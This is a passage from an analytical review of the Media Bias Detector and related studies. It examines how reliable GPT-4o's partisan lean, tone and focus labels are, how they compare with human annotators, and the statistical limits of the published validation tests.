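In the preprint, Haider and colleagues presented this under the heading "The media attacks the opposition more than defending their side". The heading in the journal article is more cautious and refers only to an inverse correlation between focus and lean. In the article, they also acknowledge that publishers may be "cheerleading" for their own side. But its introduction still describes a tendency to criticise opponents more than support allies, which the focus scores cannot establish.

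Praise and criticism of a party count the same toward focus. Among the sample articles, Breitbart's piece on the Harris ticket scored +5 for lean because it attacked Democrats, while its busing story scored +4 largely because it celebrated the legal victories of Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas. A publisher that ran equal numbers of articles attacking Democrats and praising Republicans might have a focus near zero despite its strong Republican lean.

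The published data can't separate the two. For each article, Haider and colleagues list the number of negative sentences and the number about Republicans, but not how many sentences were both. If an article has ten of each, they could be the same ten sentences or twenty different ones. The team labelled every sentence for both tone and focus, so it could calculate the overlap. Even the overlap would be an imperfect measure of criticism, because a sentence like "A gunman shot Trump at a rally" is negative and about a Republican but doesn't criticise him.

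### Attack and support on television

Dutta and colleagues, including Watts but not Rothschild, measured criticism and support separately in a November 2026 study. They analysed 408,464 news episodes that Fox News, MSNBC, CNN and the three broadcast networks aired between January 2013 and March 2025. They divided the transcripts into 3.5 million segments of about 800 words, or roughly five minutes of speech.

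Labelling all of these with GPT-4o would have cost too much, so the team had it label the segments from 10,000 episodes, then trained smaller neural networks to imitate its labels and used those networks to label the rest. One label recorded whether a segment expressed negative sentiment towards a party's views, and another whether it reinforced those views, though a segment could do both. The team also recorded whether a segment used inflammatory or derogatory language.

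| Station | Criticised the other side's views | Reinforced its own side's views | Used inflammatory language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 61.6% | 69.8% | 33.6% |
| MSNBC | 52.5% | 39.3% | 18.1% |
| CNN | 35.0% | 22.7% | 10.5% |

Here "own side" means Republicans for Fox News and Democrats for MSNBC and CNN. MSNBC and CNN criticised Republican views more often than they reinforced Democratic ones. Fox News reinforced Republican views more often than it criticised Democratic ones, but it still criticised the opposing side in a larger share of segments than either of the other networks. The two percentages for Fox News add up to more than 131, so at least 31 per cent of its segments must have done both.

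Fox News also combined the two strategies more often than one would expect from how common each was. The odds that a segment reinforced Republican views were 12.6 times as high if it also criticised Democratic views. The equivalent figure for MSNBC, with the parties reversed, was 4.2.

MSNBC and CNN mostly criticised Republicans in segments about elections, immigration, crime and foreign policy, but on climate change and social justice they did more to reinforce Democratic views than to criticise Republicans. Fox News did more reinforcing than criticising on every topic except climate change.

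The political slant of MSNBC and CNN also changed with the president. Dutta and colleagues scored segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). MSNBC's average median score fell from 46.1 in 2013-2016 to 34.3 in 2017-2020, during Trump's first term, and CNN's fell from 50.2 to 42.0. Both channels moved back towards the centre after Biden's election. Fox News moved further to the right after each election, whoever won. The 2024 articles cover only one year, under a Democratic president, so they can't show whether publishers' focus changes in the same way.

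GPT-4o might be politically biased, so Dutta and colleagues repeated their main analyses on a random subset with four other models, made by xAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The models' scores differed somewhat in political orientation, but the differences between stations remained. One model's bias is therefore unlikely to have produced the asymmetry, though the models could still share some assumptions about what counts as a Republican or Democratic view.

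At least for Fox News, the television results are evidence against the broad claim that partisan outlets mainly attack their opponents. They don't contradict the focus scores, because a segment can reinforce a party's views without mentioning the party. For example, a segment on the dangers of illegal immigration could reinforce the Republican position without naming a Republican, and if the presenter blamed Biden for the problem, most of the sentences about a party would be about Democrats.

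## Tests of the labels and of readers' trust, 2024 to 2026

During the 2024 campaign, Wang and colleagues interviewed 13 experts in journalism, communications and political science who had never used the Media Bias Detector. Eleven of them each chose two publishers and spent up to ten minutes assessing their bias with any other tools they could find online, then ten minutes doing the same with the Media Bias Detector.

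After each round, the experts rated nine statements on a seven-point scale. They clearly rated the tool higher than ordinary search on only one, its usefulness for comparing publishers quantitatively. They were hardly more likely to say that it had sharpened their awareness of bias or made them think critically, and they found it slightly harder to use. With 11 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Everyone did the ordinary search first, so practice may have affected the second round.

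Several experts doubted that a language model could judge sensitive subjects. One, who runs a journalism consultancy, kept checking the tool's ratings against what they already knew about the publishers. This is a reasonable first check, but it favours a tool whose ratings match publishers' reputations.

The team then surveyed 150 news consumers, split almost evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Of these, 76 said they "mostly" trusted the labels and 52 said they "somewhat" did. Average trust didn't change when respondents learned that AI had produced the labels, but it rose when they learned that people checked samples of them.

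Using the tool changed some specific beliefs. Respondents at first disagreed about The Wall Street Journal's economic coverage, but afterwards 101 of the 150 called it neutral. Wang and colleagues count this answer as correct, but it is correct only in that it matches the tool's label. Respondents' general views of selection and framing bias didn't change significantly, although 109 thought that using the tool over time would definitely or possibly change their views.

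People can trust a label that is wrong. Telling them that humans check the labels raised their trust, even without figures on how often the checkers disagreed with the model.

### Comparing the model with people

In their 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues said they had people review the model's answers instead of labelling the articles from scratch. They argued that reasonable people often disagree about an article's lean or tone, so a mismatch wouldn't necessarily mean the model was wrong. This method risks anchoring reviewers to the model's answer. Someone who would have scored an article +1 might approve the model's +3 because its explanation seems plausible.

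Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara warn in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) that this kind of review can affect both estimates of a model's performance and later research that uses the labels. In their experiment with 350 annotators, suggestions from a model did not make people faster.

According to the Media Bias Detector's methodology page, research assistants doing routine checks see the topic the model assigned before they decide whether it fits, but they score lean and tone without seeing the model's scores.

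For the 2026 paper, Haider and colleagues had three annotators label each item independently. They then compared the annotators with each other and with the model, using two statistics. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement on categories exceeds chance, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If two people agree on 70 per cent of sentences and chance alone would produce 40 per cent, kappa is (70 - 40) / (100 - 40) = 0.5.

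| Label | Sample | Statistic | Agreement between humans | Agreement between model and humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article lean | 50 articles | r | 0.756 | 0.800 |
| Article tone | 50 articles | r | 0.772 | 0.786 |
| Article type | 50 articles | kappa | 0.518 | 0.577 |
| Topic | 512 articles | kappa | 0.668 | 0.649 |
| Subtopic | 243 articles | kappa | 0.734 | 0.751 |
| Sentence type | 1,011 sentences | kappa | 0.574 | 0.603 |
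| Sentence tone | 1,011 sentences | kappa | 0.494 | 0.508 |
| Sentence focus | 1,011 sentences | kappa | 0.731 | 0.685 |
| Event | 791 articles | kappa | 0.922 | 0.922 |

On most labels, the model matched people about as well as people matched each other. The low figure for sentence tone may reflect disagreement among readers rather than model error, since no model can match two careful readers who disagree about whether a sentence is negative.

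The event and subtopic tests were easier than others. In the event test, annotators sorted a day's headlines into events that the tool had already named, so they couldn't identify any events it had missed. The subtopic test left out 269 articles because the annotators and the model hadn't all chosen the same topic, which probably removed many of the hard cases.

The team also ran the lean and tone prompts five times on each of 50 articles. The average correlation between runs was 0.99 for lean and 0.97 for tone, and 35 of the articles got the same lean score every time. Chance variation between runs is therefore a minor problem, though a model that misread an article the same way every time would also pass this test.

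Haider and colleagues compared the average lean of their ten publishers with two older rankings, one based on crowdsourced ratings of articles and the other on the politics of each publisher's Facebook audience. They report an R² of 0.976 for the crowdsourced ranking and 0.946 for the Facebook one. R² is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight line based on the other accounts for.

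Those are very close matches, but with only ten publishers, a few extreme ones such as Breitbart have a large effect on R². The older rankings aren't ground truth either, and *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of how GPT models classify news, treats publisher-level labels as conventions.

A language model can also reproduce publishers' reputations without reading any articles. Hernandes (2024), in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, gave GPT-4 only the web addresses of 5,877 news sites. It declined to rate about two-thirds of them, but the ratings it did give correlated at 0.89 with those of Media Bias/Fact Check and skewed slightly to the left. The Media Bias Detector reduces this risk by withholding the publisher's name. Even so, a good match between publisher averages is weak evidence that individual articles have the right scores.

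### What 50 articles can show

The correlations for lean and tone come from only 50 articles, which Haider and colleagues chose to cover the whole scale evenly. This was sensible, because a random 50 might have included few strongly partisan articles. But it probably made the correlations higher than they would be for ordinary news.

To see why, suppose that an annotator's score is the article's true lean plus a random error, and that different annotators' errors are unrelated. The expected correlation between two equally accurate annotators is then

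r = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true scores (their average squared distance from the mean) and E is the variance of each annotator's errors. If the true scores are spread evenly over the 11 points from -5 to +5, V is 10. If annotators are typically off by 1.5 points, E is 1.5² = 2.25. The correlation is 10 / 12.25 = 0.82, close to the published figures.

Now suppose the same annotators read ordinary news, most of which is near neutral. If the true scores typically differ from their mean by 1.2 points (an invented figure), V is 1.44 and the correlation falls to 1.44 / 3.69 = 0.39. The annotators are as accurate as before, but error now accounts for more of the difference between articles' scores. The fall would be smaller if people made smaller errors on neutral articles, as they probably do on reports of football results.

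This problem affects both the human and model figures, so it doesn't undermine the claim that the model does about as well as a person. It matters more for comparing individual articles. An article scored -4 is very probably more favourable to Democrats than one scored +4, but the difference between 0 and +1 could easily be noise.

The study also does not establish that the model matches people. Haider and colleagues call the model's agreement with humans "statistically indistinguishable" from humans' agreement with each other because the 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty in each estimate, overlap. For lean, the interval runs from 0.602 to 0.875 between humans and from 0.682 to 0.890 between the model and humans. With intervals this wide, the model could be noticeably better or worse than a person and the difference could go undetected. To show that the model and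 a person are equivalent, the team would have to decide how large a difference would matter and then rule out a difference of that size.

The sentence test is more precise because it has many more items. For focus, the interval for agreement between humans is 0.701 to 0.761, and the interval for agreement between the model and humans is 0.653 to 0.717. The intervals barely overlap, so the model may well be slightly worse than a person at identifying which party a sentence is about.

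### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

Haider and colleagues reply that random mistakes matter less across hundreds or thousands of articles combined. This is right for average lean. If errors are independent and typically 1.5 points on a single article, the error in an average of 10,000 articles is about 1.5 / √10,000 = 0.015 points.

Averaging over many stories doesn't reduce a slant that the model and annotators share. If they all scored abortion stories one point too far towards Democrats, the average would also be one point off, and their agreement would still look excellent. Pearson's r wouldn't reveal even a constant slant in the model alone, because adding one point to all its scores leaves r unchanged.

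The team acknowledges that both GPT-4o and the human raters may be biased. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that GPT models lean left, and they rely on comparisons between publishers. These comparisons remove a slant only if it shifts every publisher's scores by the same amount. If the model exaggerates or softens partisan differences, the gaps between publishers are wrong too. A panel with equal numbers of Democratic and Republican raters could at least test whether ratings depend on the rater's party.

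Having many articles helps less with topics, because mistakes about a rare category don't cancel out. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 articles are about gun laws. If the model correctly labels 900 of these but wrongly adds 1 per cent of the other 99,000, the total will be 1,890, almost twice the true number. The 512-article test doesn't measure this problem well because the team represented every topic equally where possible, so rare topics weren't rare in the sample.

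### Evidence from other studies

Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, found that language models can exaggerate partisan differences. The study compared the labels of left, centre or right that AllSides's experts gave 9,830 articles with those given by GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3. Chatterjee estimated how far a more positive treatment of a subject moved the label to the left or right. For partisan subjects such as Donald Trump, Barack Obama and healthcare, the models' labels moved in the same direction as the experts' but roughly two to three times as far.

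Training GPT-4o-mini on the experts' labels brought its results closer to the experts'. Haider and colleagues did no such training, but they use the larger GPT-4o to rate lean, on an 11-point scale instead of in three categories, so their scores may not be exaggerated by the same amount. The study also used Llama to measure how positive each article was, which may have inflated the effect for Llama's own labels.

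*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a study of three models on six labelling tasks, found the opposite problem. All three models labelled strong political opinions as milder than they were. When they labelled texts by their stance on abortion, they overused "neutral" and underestimated the share that expressed opposition by 24 to 40 percentage points. None of the four types of prompt tested fixed the errors for every model.

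If GPT-4o did the same with news, partisan articles would score too close to zero, and The Wall Street Journal might look more neutral than it is. If it exaggerated instead, the gap between Fox News and The New York Times would look too wide. The order of the publishers could still be right in either case. The 50-article correlations can't rule out either distortion, because stretching or shrinking all the model's scores by the same factor also leaves r unchanged.

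Including examples in a prompt can considerably improve a model's labels on some tasks. Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, tested how well 13 models judged whether a sentence's wording was biased. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.68 with no examples and 0.83 with two human-labelled examples and explanations. The Media Bias Detector's prompts contain no examples, so adding some might be a simple way to improve its labels.

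Horych and colleagues also had three cheaper models label a large set of sentences, and trained a small classifier on 48,330 of them. The classifier did better than the models that labeled its training data and came close to one trained on human labels. But it was more likely to flag neutral sentences as biased, and small changes to a sentence more easily caused it to make errors.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied how labelling errors affect research conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time. On tasks involving ideology or framing, the error rate was above 65 per cent for some combinations of model and prompt. The models missed real effects more often than they produced false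 ones.

Wrong conclusions were no less likely on tasks where human annotators agreed closely, so good agreement figures do not show that every finding based on the labels is sound. The risk was greatest for results near the threshold of statistical significance and fell as effects grew. Labelling errors of this kind are therefore less likely to overturn the finding of a large gap between horse-race and policy coverage than the finding of a slight Republican shift in headlines.

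*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) is more reassuring. Across four tasks and three models, the best predictor of whether a model agreed with an annotator was how much people disagreed about the text, rather than demographic differences between annotators. This supports the view of Haider and colleagues that some labels are hard for everyone. But a model that agreed equally well with men and women could still score environmental stories too far towards Democrats.

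Researchers can partly correct a model's slant by having experts label a random sample of the same articles. Suppose the model gives a publisher an average lean of -1.0, but scores the sampled articles 0.3 points further towards Democrats than the experts do. The corrected average is -0.7, though any slant in the experts' judgements remains.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared two more elaborate methods of this kind. Both had little bias with large datasets, but the one that often performed better was less consistent across datasets. Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections reduced false findings but also caused more real ones to be missed.

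The lab may already have many of the human labels it would need. The Media Bias Detector's methodology page sets a target of 20 articles a day for research assistants to score for lean and tone without seeing the model's answers. At that rate they would score about 7,300 articles a year, compared with the 50 in the published test. If the lab released these scores, other researchers could look for slants by topic and publisher. They would have to adjust for the sampling, which deliberately overrepresents strongly partisan articles.

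### Dependence on OpenAI

Haider and colleagues name GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as the tool's models in their September 2026 paper. As of July 2026, the Media Bias Detector's methodology page still listed GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the page appears to be out of date. GPT-4o is therefore the most recent model the team has publicly named for scoring lean. It's unclear whether the lab has since switched to a newer model, or whether OpenAI still offers GPT-4o.

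The team didn't compare its labels with those of other model families such as Claude, Gemini or Grok, though it says this would be useful. Dutta and colleagues repeated their television analysis with four other models, but they used different prompts and studied broadcast transcripts instead of articles. A similar test on the 50 news articles would take little work, since the human scores for comparison already exist.

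Newer models may label articles more accurately, but changing models could create false trends. If a replacement scored every article half a point further towards Republicans, all the publishers would seem to move right on the day of the switch. The lab could measure the difference by having both models label the same articles, but only while OpenAI still offers the old one. If the lab used a model with publicly downloadable weights, it could keep a copy and rerun it at any time.
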